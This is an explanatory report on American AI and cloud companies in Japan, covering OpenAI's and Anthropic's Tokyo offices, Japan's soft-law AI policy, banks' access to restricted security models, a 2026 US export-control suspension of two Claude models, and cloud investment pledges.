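# Foreign AI companies in Japan: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, AWS and Oracle

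## Japan's AI policy and OpenAI's arrival in Tokyo

Since 2024, the leading American AI companies have built up a presence in Japan. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have opened offices in Tokyo. Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle, which rent out computing power, have promised large investments. Many of the companies' agreements with the Japanese state are not legally binding, which is consistent with Japan's general approach to governing AI.

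### Soft law and its institutions

Japan governs AI mainly through soft law, meaning government guidance and voluntary commitments with no penalties for breaking them. Ministries publish guidelines and rely on companies to follow them to keep the trust of officials and customers. Binding laws on personal data, copyright and finance still apply to AI companies.

The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, follows this pattern. It requires companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate cases of harm and issue advice, but it imposes no fines. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's shared computer systems, describes the act's purpose as promoting innovation while dealing with risk in *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026). The agency's *ガバメントAIの取組について* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who told parliament in October 2025 that Japan should become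 the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

Abroad, Japan has pursued the same approach through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's 2023 presidency. It produced a voluntary code of conduct under which developers of advanced AI agree, among other things, to look for risks before and after release. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects companies' own reports on how they follow the code. OpenAI (2025) says it contributed to the pilot of that monitoring.

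The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), founded in February 2024, works on methods for evaluating AI systems. It can publish test guidance and examine a model with the developer's consent, but it cannot license models or order them off the market. In December 2025 Takaichi told two ministers to expand it towards a target of 200 people, comparable to its British counterpart, according to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026). A larger staff would not in itself give the institute new powers.

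### The Tokyo office

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met then Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo in April 2023 and hinted at opening an office there, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Japanese optimized GPT-4 Turbo* (2024). OpenAI (2024) announced the office on 14 April 2024 (15 April in Tokyo) as its first in Asia. It had previously opened offices in London and Dublin.

At the press conference, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said more than 2 million people in Japan used the company's services each week. According to Dentsu-ho's *OpenAI Opens First Asian Office in Tokyo* (2024), he also praised the ruling party's AI white paper and the Hiroshima AI Process. His praise is weak evidence that soft law drew OpenAI to Tokyo, because a company courting a host government would praise its policies in any case. The number of users is a plainer commercial reason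 for opening an office there.

Tadao Nagasaki, who had run AWS's Japanese business, became president of OpenAI Japan and still held the post in June 2026. He planned to have 10 to 20 local employees by the end of 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens Tokyo office and debuts custom GPT-4 version for Japan* (2024). OpenAI listed public affairs, sales, communications and operations as their functions, but not research. OpenAI's later announcements about Japan, on its government work in 2025 and on its economic proposals, don't include a headcount, so the planned figure is a poor guide to the office's present size.

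### A GPT-4 for Japanese

When OpenAI opened its Tokyo office, it also introduced a version of GPT-4, then its leading model, customised for Japanese. The customised model was meant to fix problems that had largely to do with tokens. A token is a word or part of a word; language models read and write text in tokens, and customers are billed by the token. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Its designers build its vocabulary from a large sample of writing by repeatedly joining the sequences of bytes that most often occur together.

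Early tokenizers were built from mostly English samples, so a common English word usually became a single token. Most Japanese characters take three bytes in the standard computer encoding, against one for an English letter, and the less common characters appeared too rarely in the samples for the tokenizer to join their bytes into one token. A single character could therefore take two or three tokens. The extra tokens raised the user's bill and, because a model writes its answer one token at a time, lengthened the wait.

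OpenAI said the custom model was better at translating and summarising Japanese, cost less to use and ran up to 3 times faster than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. Speak, an app for learning English, had early access. Its Japanese explanations of learners' mistakes came 2.8 times faster, and its token cost fell by 47%. In the Japanese text of its announcement, OpenAI attributed the saving to using fewer tokens.

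Suppose an app uses GPT-4 Turbo to produce 100,000 explanations a month, each 1,000 tokens long. At the list price of the time, 30 dollars per million output tokens, those 100 million tokens would cost 3,000 dollars. A 47% cut would reduce the bill to 1,590 dollars. The volumes are invented, and only the percentage comes from Speak.

OpenAI published little evidence for the model. It released a side-by-side speed demonstration and one customer's results, and its figure of "up to" 3 times is a maximum rather than an average. It gave no test scores for its claim of better translation and summaries, so outside buyers could judge quality only by trying the model.

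Few buyers seem to have had the chance to use the custom model. OpenAI planned a broader release "in the coming months" through its API, which lets other companies build its models into their own software, but it appears never to have announced that release. In May 2024, a month after the Tokyo launch, it brought out GPT-4o, a general model with a new tokenizer that had a larger vocabulary. In OpenAI's sample, a Japanese sentence shrank from 37 tokens to 26, and each token cost half as much as on GPT-4 Turbo. The monthly bill for the imaginary app above would drop to about 1,050 dollars, well below its bill with the custom model at Speak's rate of savings.

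GPT-4o made a separate Japanese model hard to justify on price. The case is less clear on speed, since OpenAI said GPT-4o was twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo and the custom GPT-4 up to three times as fast. It is a fairly safe inference from the prices and dates that GPT-4o displaced the custom model. Japanese users now get the same general models as everyone else. In October 2026, OpenAI's Japanese home page, *研究と実用化*, promoted GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 Terra.

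### First customers and the SoftBank venture

When the office opened, its customers included the air-conditioner maker Daikin, the online retailer Rakuten and Toyota Connected, a software company in the Toyota group. They were using ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to automate processes, analyse data and prepare internal reports.

OpenAI presented Yokosuka, a port city south of Tokyo, as its public-sector showcase. Over the preceding year, the city had given almost all its employees access to ChatGPT, and 80% of them reported being more productive. OpenAI also said the city had formed a network with 21 local governments, including the Tokyo Metropolitan Government and Kobe, to share what worked. The 80% figure is based on employees' opinions, as reported by OpenAI, so it shows that they liked the tool but doesn't measure how much more work they got done.

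In February 2025, OpenAI and SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms and investment group, announced a much larger commercial plan, a joint venture. Capacity Media's *OpenAI, SoftBank launch joint venture to bring AI agents to Japan* reports that the two companies would own it equally and that Japanese companies would get priority access to specialised OpenAI models under the name "Cristal intelligence". The venture would also build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. SoftBank Group said at the time that it would spend 3 billion dollars a year on OpenAI's products across its own companies.

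The venture, SB OAI Japan, launched nine months later, on 5 November 2025 (SoftBank Group, 2025). By then the product's name was spelled "Crystal intelligence" and its description was more modest: OpenAI's latest enterprise products, packaged with the work of integrating them into a customer's systems. It would be sold only in Japan, starting in 2026. The description no longer mentioned the specialised Japanese models. SoftBank Corp.'s chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, told investors that the service was on course for 2026 and called it one of the company's "promising seeds for growth" (SoftBank, 2025).

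SoftBank Corp. is the venture's first test site. Its staff have made about 2.5 million custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, according to Converge Digest, but that figure doesn't show how many are in use. In February 2026, SoftBank (2026) described early deployments within the company and further work on quality, security and operational readiness, with rollout planned "within 2026". It is unclear whether the venture has since won many customers outside the SoftBank group. SoftBank Group is also one of OpenAI's largest investors, so its own use of the product is weak evidence of demand among companies without a stake.

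### OpenAI and the government's own AI system

Gennai is the Japanese government's in-house generative AI website, where officials can chat with a model, search past answers to parliament, check the style of official documents or look up the law. The Digital Agency built it and began testing it with its own staff in May 2025.

On 2 October 2025, Japan's Digital Agency and OpenAI announced that they would work together. Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency to Cooperate with OpenAI* (2025) reported that agency staff would get a tool running on an OpenAI model, and that the two were considering jointly developing an application for administrative work. The Japan Times added that other ministries could use the joint services once the security was good enough. OpenAI went further, describing Gennai itself as "powered by OpenAI's advanced AI technology".

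The agency's documents do not support that. In November 2025, a month after the announcement, the chat models available to staff in Gennai were two versions of Claude and AWS's Nova Lite. On 29 May 2026 they were three versions of Claude and Nova Lite. The Digital Agency's *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), a set of slides from September, lists only Claude and Nova as of March 2026. Of the 14 releases up to 30 October 2026 on the agency's English page, *Government AI GENAI*, only the October 2025 announcement has OpenAI in its title.

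These lists cover only the chat tool, so the agency may still use OpenAI models in other work. But Anthropic or AWS supplies the models for the function that most officials use. This matters more as Gennai grows. It had about 1,200 users at the Digital Agency in its first year. By the end of May 2026, about 100,000 officials had access, and the agency plans to include 180,000 across all ministries in the full pilot.

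Part of the reason is probably how the government buys AI. Gennai runs only on the Government Cloud, a set of commercial cloud services that have passed a security assessment called ISMAP. The agency requires the models to process data inside Japan, and its contracts bar suppliers from training on what officials type in. Claude and Nova are both available through AWS, and the agency adapted Gennai's web application from an AWS design. OpenAI did not yet have ISMAP certification in October 2025 and said only that it would pursue it.

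Foreign suppliers also compete with Japanese ones. In May 2026 the agency signed contracts to test five domestic models in Gennai, from NTT Data, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and SoftBank, and it plans to buy the best of them from fiscal 2027. SoftBank also sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese companies.

### The economic blueprint and Hitachi

Three weeks after the Gennai announcement, OpenAI presented an economic policy "blueprint" in *AI in Japan* (2025). It has three pillars: wide access to AI, from students to small firms and public bodies; investment in data centres, chip factories and renewable energy; and education and retraining. OpenAI put the possible gain at more than 100 trillion yen, or as much as 16% of GDP. The two figures are roughly equivalent, since Japan's GDP is somewhat above 600 trillion yen a year. OpenAI attributes the estimate to "independent analyses" that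 *AI in Japan* does not name.

The document is best read as advocacy by a company that would sell much of what it recommends. It forecasts a Japanese data-centre market of over 5 trillion yen by 2028 and calls for sustained national investment to match, but OpenAI commits none of its own money in the announcement. The document also praises Japan's "flexible intellectual-property framework", with which Japanese publishers and artists have been less satisfied.

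Data centres were also the main subject of OpenAI's first agreement with Hitachi, an industrial group that makes power-grid equipment, trains and large computer systems. According to Hitachi (2025), the two companies signed a memorandum on 2 October 2025 to explore ways to ease the load on power grids, secure equipment with long delivery times, standardise prefabricated buildings and supply cooling and storage. Hitachi would also look at building OpenAI's models into Lumada, its line of digital services. The plans concerned data centres worldwide, and the memorandum named no site in Japan.

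The agreement of 17 June 2026 covers software. Many Japanese banks and utilities run on old programs whose developers have retired, and often nobody fully understands the code. Engineers from both companies will use Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to read the source code and reconstruct its specification. They then plan to extend the method to testing the replacement system. Hitachi wants to sell the result to financial institutions first and to other industries later (Hitachi, 2026). The potential market is large, since Hitachi's president, Toshiaki Tokunaga, says about 15,000 Hitachi-supported systems are in operation in Japan.

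Hitachi also plans to obtain OpenAI's models for cybersecurity through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved defenders access to them. Hitachi's security specialists would be the first to use them, to find and fix weaknesses in the company's systems. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI deepens Japan footprint with Hitachi deal* (2026) described this as early access to OpenAI's frontier models, but Hitachi's announcement describes the access as a plan. The announcement does not include a contract value, a deadline or the name of any bank.

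The arrangement is not exclusive either. Twelve days earlier, Hitachi had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme giving selected organisations a restricted model for defensive security work (Hitachi, 2026). Hitachi also has partnerships with Anthropic and Google Cloud.

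## Anthropic's Tokyo office, its safety agreement and its restricted models

Anthropic opened its Tokyo office, its first in the Asia-Pacific region, in the last week of October 2025, a year and a half after OpenAI opened its own. Hidetoshi Tojo runs the Japanese business. According to Anthropic, he previously built up the Japanese operation of Snowflake, a cloud data company, and led teams at Google Cloud Japan and Microsoft. Like OpenAI's Tadao Nagasaki, he came from selling American cloud services to Japanese companies. Anthropic promised to hire "across various teams" but gave no number.

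### Amodei's visit and the first partners

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Tokyo for the opening. He met Prime Minister Takaichi and spoke to members of a digital policy committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). In the same week, Anthropic joined the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process. It had signed up to the framework itself in 2023, and joining the group added no legal duties.

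Anthropic already had customers in Japan when it opened the office. Rakuten was using Claude for programming, Panasonic had built it into consumer products, and Nomura Research Institute, an IT and consulting firm, said it had cut document analysis from hours to minutes. Classmethod, which helps companies move to the cloud, reported a tenfold gain in productivity and said Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had generated 99% of the code in a recent project. The share of code a model writes is a poor measure of the time engineers save, since they still have to specify and check the work. Anthropic also said its annualised revenue in Asia-Pacific had grown more than tenfold in a year, but did not give the starting figure or Japan's share.

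In 2026 Anthropic formed an alliance with NEC, the Japanese IT group. In June the two companies and eight financial institutions began a joint initiative to explore AI in financial services, according to Telecompaper's *NEC, Anthropic and eight financial institutions launch AI collaboration initiative*. The members include Daiwa Securities, the insurers Sumitomo Life and Meiji Yasuda, and Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group, one of Japan's three megabanks. They want systems that meet the industry's demands for security, reliability and accuracy, but they have not yet announced a product. NEC, like SoftBank, works with a foreign AI company and also has its own model. NEC's model is on trial in Gennai.

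### The memorandum with J-AISI

Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the government's institute for AI evaluation methods, on 29 October 2025. Such a memorandum states an intent to work together and normally has no legal force. According to the summary in J-AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the two sides agreed to exchange information and good practice on "methods for companies to evaluate" the capabilities, limitations and risks of AI models. They will also keep exchanging views on where the technology is heading.

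The summary also includes a longer-term aim, which differs between the Japanese and English versions. The partners support work on common international standards in the Japanese version and on internationally applicable "tools and benchmarks" in the English one. The English aim is more modest, because a benchmark measures how a model performs, while a standard can also set the result it has to reach.

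In both versions, companies carry out the evaluations and J-AISI discusses with them how to do so. The summary does not give J-AISI a right to test models before release, promise it access or set a timetable. J-AISI may still examine a Claude model if Anthropic agrees, but it could have done that without a memorandum.

Anthropic's work with the American and British institutes goes further. Its formal agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dating from August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute, provides for access to major new models before their release. Anthropic describes its relationship with the UK's AI Security Institute more loosely, as "ongoing work", but the British institute has also tested its models. In November 2024 the two institutes carried out their first joint evaluation of a Claude model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

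The gap remained in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a powerful general model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, the British institute, private outside organisations and the company's own teams as having spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before the launch. J-AISI is not on the list. The institute and Anthropic's Japanese unit have both belonged to a working group on AI threats to banks since May 2026, but they don't appear to have published a joint evaluation of any model.

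### The banks and Claude Mythos

Japan's most important dealings with Anthropic concerned Claude Mythos, a model that the company announced on 7 April 2026 but would not sell to the public. The model is very good at finding unknown weaknesses in software, which helps defenders repair them before an attack but could also help attackers break in. Anthropic therefore gave the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

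Participants run the model on their own systems to look for flaws and draft fixes, and are restricted in disclosing what it finds, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release after one such search.

Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA), which regulates banks, insurers and securities firms, called a meeting on 24 April. The heads of the megabanks and their security chiefs attended, along with the governor of the Bank of Japan and the head of the stock exchange. Satsuki Katayama, the minister for finance and financial services, called the danger "a threat that is already upon us", according to the FSA's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). She argued that finance needs more protection than other industries because banks are linked to each other and trade in real time, so an attack on one could quickly damage markets and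 public confidence. The megabanks told her that no bank could work out the scale of the threat alone.

Katayama proposed a working group that "one might call a Japanese version of Project Glasswing". The comparison was generous, because Glasswing gives its members access to a model, while the Japanese group offers only a forum. When a reporter asked whether the group would try to restrict such AI, she doubted that anyone could, because a comparable system might one day be as freely available as Linux. If the technology was going to spread anyway, Japan's best option was to use it early for defence.

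### Asking Washington for a company's product

Japan went through the US Treasury to get access to Mythos. Katayama dined with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 11 May and met him again for 35 minutes the next morning. According to the FSA's transcript, she told reporters afterwards that the US side would share what it had learned from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. She did not disclose until 22 May that Bessent had also told her of plans to give Japan's government and companies access to Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026).

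The megabanks themselves asked Bessent for access to Mythos on 12 May. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that the US side signalled it would consider their request favourably. A source went further, telling Reuters that all three banks would get access in about two weeks, according to Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*. The banks declined to comment.

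The working group first met on 14 May. Okasaka, reporting for Reuters, counted 36 members and said Mizuho's chief information security officer was the chair. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting”* (2026) lists members including the megabanks, Seven Bank, Rakuten Bank, and the associations of regional banks and credit cooperatives. It also lists J-AISI, the National Cybersecurity Office, the Bank of Japan and twelve technology companies, among them Anthropic Japan, AWS, Google, Microsoft Japan, NEC and Hitachi. Reuters described OpenAI's member as its Japanese unit, but the FSA lists the American parent, OpenAI Group PBC.

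The Financial Services Agency keeps the group's discussions secret because they concern cybersecurity. Their first public result came on 22 May, when the agency asked the institutions it supervises to take short-term measures against the new threat. Its *Request Regarding Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026) explains that frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, speeds up both the discovery and the repair of weaknesses.

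Amari (2026), in *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense*, calls the document a joint "emergency directive" of the FSA and the Bank of Japan. He reports that the two institutions urged banks to focus their resources where the risk is greatest and to move towards "zero-trust" security, in which a system checks every user and device each time instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The FSA itself calls the document a "request", in line with Japan's preference for soft law. Banks still have good reason to comply, because the FSA supervises them.

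### GPT-5.5 first, Mythos four days later

OpenAI's model arrived before Anthropic's. On 29 May Katayama met OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who told her the company would give certain Japanese financial institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. A memorandum set out the terms, and OpenAI coordinated the move with the US government. Reporters asked her whether the banks already had access or would get it later, and she replied that access "has been granted, and that work will now begin". She left it to the institutions to identify themselves, but Jiji Press' *Japan’s 3 Megabanks to Gain Access to OpenAI’s New AI Model* (2026) had already named them as the banking arms of the three megabanks.

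Katayama also suggested that the wait for Mythos was longer because US officials were probably still weighing an executive order and Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War, according to the FSA's transcript. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful purpose", and that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. The idea that this dispute delayed Japan's access is a guess. Katayama said she had asked OpenAI about it and got no clear answer.

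To explain to the Japanese public why the American model GPT-5.5 mattered, the Japanese minister cited the UK's AI Security Institute, which had found that the model passed a certain threshold of capability. J-AISI's memorandum with Anthropic was seven months old at the time.

On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more companies and organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Katayama said that night that the Japanese government and "some" financial institutions could now use Mythos Preview. She would not name the institutions or say how many there were.

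The Financial Services Agency's transcript of that night is the fullest account of the arrangement. The banks contracted directly with Anthropic, and the Japanese government paid nothing towards the contracts. Katayama said that Anthropic was in principle a private company, but acknowledged that government was playing the leading role. She credited the result to the promise between the two finance ministries, which had taken three weeks instead of two. She understood that Japan could now access the model, but did not know when testing would start.

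Part of the difficulty is that outside IT companies built much of the Japanese banks' software, often to run on the banks' own computers rather than in a public cloud, and these companies' engineers would do much of the testing. Katayama saw an advantage in this, because an IT company that learned how to prepare one bank's systems could apply the lesson at its other clients. In FSA remarks on 3 June, she said she hoped the benefits would reach the whole country. Hitachi, which supports many such systems, joined Glasswing two days later. But the contracts are private and the programme limits what its members may disclose, so the knowledge may spread more slowly than she hoped, especially to hospitals and power companies that share no supplier with the megabanks.

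### The June 2026 directive

A week after Japan got Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two newer models built on the same technology. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to block dangerous security work. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, and only selected users could use it. Both models were available for about three days.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, early on the morning of 13 June in Japan, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US Commerce Department. Export controls usually restrict sending goods or technology abroad, but this order barred all foreign nationals from the two models, including engineers in Osaka, Japanese citizens working in California and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm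 Greenberg Traurig, it was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, including Americans, which was the only sure way to obey the order. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains. Many companies also build Claude into their software and pass on requests from employees or customers whom Anthropic cannot see.

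Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the technique was narrow, that it had found only minor, known flaws, and that other models on sale, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. If it was right, the order denied Japanese defenders a capability they could still get from OpenAI, whose model stayed available.

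American commentators disagreed about the motive for the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether it was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought the company had invited the order by describing its own product as a kind of weapon.

### Tokyo's response

EFE's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026) reported that Katayama had asked Washington for an explanation. On 16 June she told reporters she had not yet received a "precise and official" one. Her main worry was that attackers might have used the models during the three days they were on general release. If the United States was going to control the release of information about this, she wanted Japan to be treated as well as any other country.

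She was calmer about losing the technology. According to the FSA's transcript, she said any suspension was "not necessarily a major issue" because Japan was still setting up its test environment. This suggests that the banks had done little with Mythos in the two weeks since they got access, so the interruption did little harm. It would have done more a few months later, once the model was part of their routine security work.

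It is unclear whether Japan also lost Mythos Preview. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said all its other models would stay on, which should have included the Preview. But on 24 June Katayama said of Mythos, "It is currently suspended," and added that Bessent expected it back shortly. She may have meant Mythos 5, or the banks may have lost access to the older model in practice. Neither Anthropic nor the banks seem to have clarified this.

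Katayama announced the same day that the megabanks would have another option, Google's CodeMender, which finds weaknesses in code, writes repairs and automates applying them. She said banks would not have to send source code abroad, which had been a major concern for them, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs data centres in Japan. Google's terms also ruled out storing customers' data or training on it, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. She said some other companies' terms allowed temporary storage, but did not name them. Anthropic was requiring customers' data to be stored for 30 days for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

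Washington relaxed the order for American users first, and more than 100 companies and institutions regained Mythos 5 in late June, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Japanese users had been without it for about two and a half weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

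The return of Mythos 5 to Japan is harder to date. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide but Mythos 5 returned only to the separately approved group of American organisations. In August, Amari wrote that major Japanese financial institutions had secured access to Mythos, but did not say which version.

### What the banks had found by autumn

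None of the megabanks appears to have published how many flaws Mythos or GPT-5.5 found in its systems, or how serious they were. This is normal, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how much the access improved the banks' security, though the extra work it caused is easier to see.

After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, write or obtain a patch (a small correction to the software), test that the patch doesn't break anything else, and install it, sometimes with the system switched off. AI has made finding flaws much faster than fixing them. In June the head of Japan's banking lobby warned that banks might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if advanced AI became a serious threat, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). Katayama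 said that banks could not fix everything at once and had to decide what to repair first, as Jiji Press' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026) reported.

By September they were under strain. The business magazine Toyo Keizai (2026) reported that one major bank had enlarged its cybersecurity team over the summer from about 300 people to about 500, but staff said they were still short of people. About 50 were the bank's own employees, transferred from other posts or given the work on top of their existing jobs, and many of the others came from IT and consulting firms. The bank had installed more patches that summer than in an average year.

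Most of that load probably did not come from the bank's own testing. The patches were for operating systems and other software used worldwide, and the number of publicly reported weaknesses in such software has jumped since May. The US government's database listed 57,908 in the first eight months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. At that average pace, the year's total would be about 87,000. Toyo Keizai expects it to pass 100,000, which would take more than 10,000 a month from September to December.

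The magazine links the surge to the arrival of Mythos. The timing fits, though other AI models have also become better at finding flaws. A bank has to install the patches whether or not it has access to Mythos. Toyo Keizai reports growing concern among security staff that a bank will soon have to take its own systems offline.

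## What the cloud companies pledged, and what building it requires

The cloud companies' plans for Japan involve far more money than OpenAI's and Anthropic's Tokyo offices. In the first four months of 2024, AWS, Microsoft and Oracle promised a combined total of about $26 billion, mostly for data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. Microsoft promised another $10 billion in April 2026. The companies have published much less about how much of this money they have spent.

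### The pledges

AWS pledged first, announcing on 19 January 2024 that it would invest 2.26 trillion yen (then about 15 billion dollars) in its existing cloud sites in Tokyo and Osaka by 2027, according to Amazon's *AWS plans to invest 2.26 trillion yen into its Japanese cloud infrastructure* (2024). Microsoft followed in April with a pledge of 2.9 billion dollars over two years, and also promised to open a research lab in Tokyo and teach AI skills to three million people. A few days later, Oracle (2024) said it would spend more than 8 billion dollars over ten years to expand its Japanese cloud and hire local engineers to run it.

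Google's programme is older and much smaller. Google says it set aside 730 million dollars for 2021 to 2024, which included its first Japanese data centre, in Inzai, east of Tokyo, and Topaz, an undersea cable to Canada. It doesn't appear to have announced a newer sum for Japan.

| Company | Announced | Sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2022 | $730 million | 2021–2024 | about $0.18 billion |
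| AWS | January 2024 | 2.26 trillion yen (about $15.2 billion) | 2023–2027 | 452 billion yen (about $3 billion) |
| Microsoft | April 2024 | $2.9 billion | two years | $1.45 billion |
| Oracle | April 2024 | more than $8 billion | ten years | more than $0.8 billion |
| Microsoft | April 2026 | $10 billion | 2026–2029 | $2.5 billion |

Microsoft's second pledge is more than three times its first but runs for twice as long, so the yearly average rises by about 72%.

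The annual average for AWS's new investment depends on when the period starts. Data Center Dynamics' *AWS to invest $15bn in cloud computing in Japan* spread the money over three years, at more than 5 billion dollars a year. AWS's own totals suggest five years. The company invested 1.51 trillion yen from 2011 to 2022, and AWS (2024) gives a total of 3.77 trillion yen for 2011 to 2027, so the new money has to cover 2023 to 2027. That averages 452 billion yen a year, still about 3.6 times the earlier average.

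AWS made its pledge in yen when a dollar bought about 148 yen. By April 2026, Microsoft was converting at 160 yen to the dollar. At that rate, AWS's pledge is worth about $14.1 billion and buys fewer imported processors than it would have in 2024.

### What the totals include

Each of these sums covers more than new buildings. AWS spent its earlier 1.51 trillion yen to "construct, connect, operate, and maintain" its data centres, so the figure included running costs. Oracle announced its investment together with an expansion of its support staff. Microsoft's 10 billion dollars covers infrastructure, cybersecurity and training, but the company has not said how much goes to each. It gave a figure for only one programme in its announcement, a research grant scheme worth 1 million dollars, or 0.01% of the total.

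Processors also make the comparison harder, because they can cost more than the building that houses them and companies usually replace them after about five years, while the building lasts for decades. Oracle may therefore pay for some of the same capacity twice under its ten-year pledge.

Some totals also include money that companies had already spent or announced. AWS's *Japan Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 3.77 trillion yen as "committed investment" by 2027, although AWS had spent 40% of it before it made the 2024 pledge. At a 2025 summit of Pacific economies, Amazon presented a total of more than 40 billion dollars for 14 of them, which consisted of investments it had already announced.

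Amazon spends even more on its Japanese business as a whole, investing more than 1.5 trillion yen in 2025 alone, according to 山川 (2026), in *アマゾンが2025年に1.5兆円以上を日本に投資、インフラ整備・運営やサービス・技術開発など*. But that figure includes warehouses, deliveries and staff as well as data centres, so it doesn't show whether AWS is keeping its promise.

Different companies can also count the same building. Telecompaper's *AirTrunk plans USD 20 bln investment in new Japanese data centres* reported in December 2026 that AirTrunk, an Australia-based company that builds data centres and rents them to cloud companies, plans to invest about 20 billion dollars in Japan. If one of the American companies becomes a tenant, it could count its rent towards its pledge while AirTrunk counts the construction cost towards its own. Adding up the announced figures would then overstate the investment.

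AWS's estimate of the economic benefit also calls for caution. AWS says the 2.26 trillion yen will add 5.57 trillion yen to Japan's GDP and support 30,500 jobs a year, but that its previous 1.51 trillion yen added only 1.46 trillion yen and supported about 7,100 jobs. Most of the difference probably comes from what AWS counted, since it attributes only about 7,000 of the 30,500 jobs to building and running data centres in its fact sheet.

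### Azure on Japanese processors

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, already has data centres in Japan. The most unusual part of Microsoft's 2026 pledge would also let Azure customers use other companies' graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, in data centres run by SoftBank and Sakura Internet, a cloud company based in Osaka.

A robotics company, for example, would log in to Azure and manage its project with Microsoft's software, but its models would be trained on a Japanese partner's GPUs. The model and the training data would stay in Japan, and the company would get the results through its Azure applications. The Nation (Thailand) reported that customers could complete their data processing on the partners' machines.

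The partnerships could let Microsoft offer more computing power in Japan without building all of it, and win customers who want a Japanese operator. The partners would reach companies that already use Azure. According to *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, from Japan's Digital Agency, Sakura's cloud is the only domestically developed service in the Government Cloud.

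The plan was less advanced than the announcement suggested. Microsoft wrote that domestic providers "will offer" GPU services through Azure, and Prime Minister Takaichi praised customers' ability to use them. On the same day, Sakura Internet told shareholders in *Regarding Certain Media Reports Concerning the Company* (2026) that the two companies had "commenced consideration" of joint development. In the Japanese version, Sakura added that they were in talks but had decided nothing specific yet. Sakura's wording is the better guide to the plan's status in April, because a listed company has to be careful about what it tells investors.

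SoftBank does have suitable hardware. It started an AI computing platform in December 2025 with 1,224 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and plans to expand it to more than 4,000, according to SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025). Nvidia sells these chips in cabinets of 72, so the first stage fills 17 cabinets. Each cabinet draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so together they draw about 2 megawatts.

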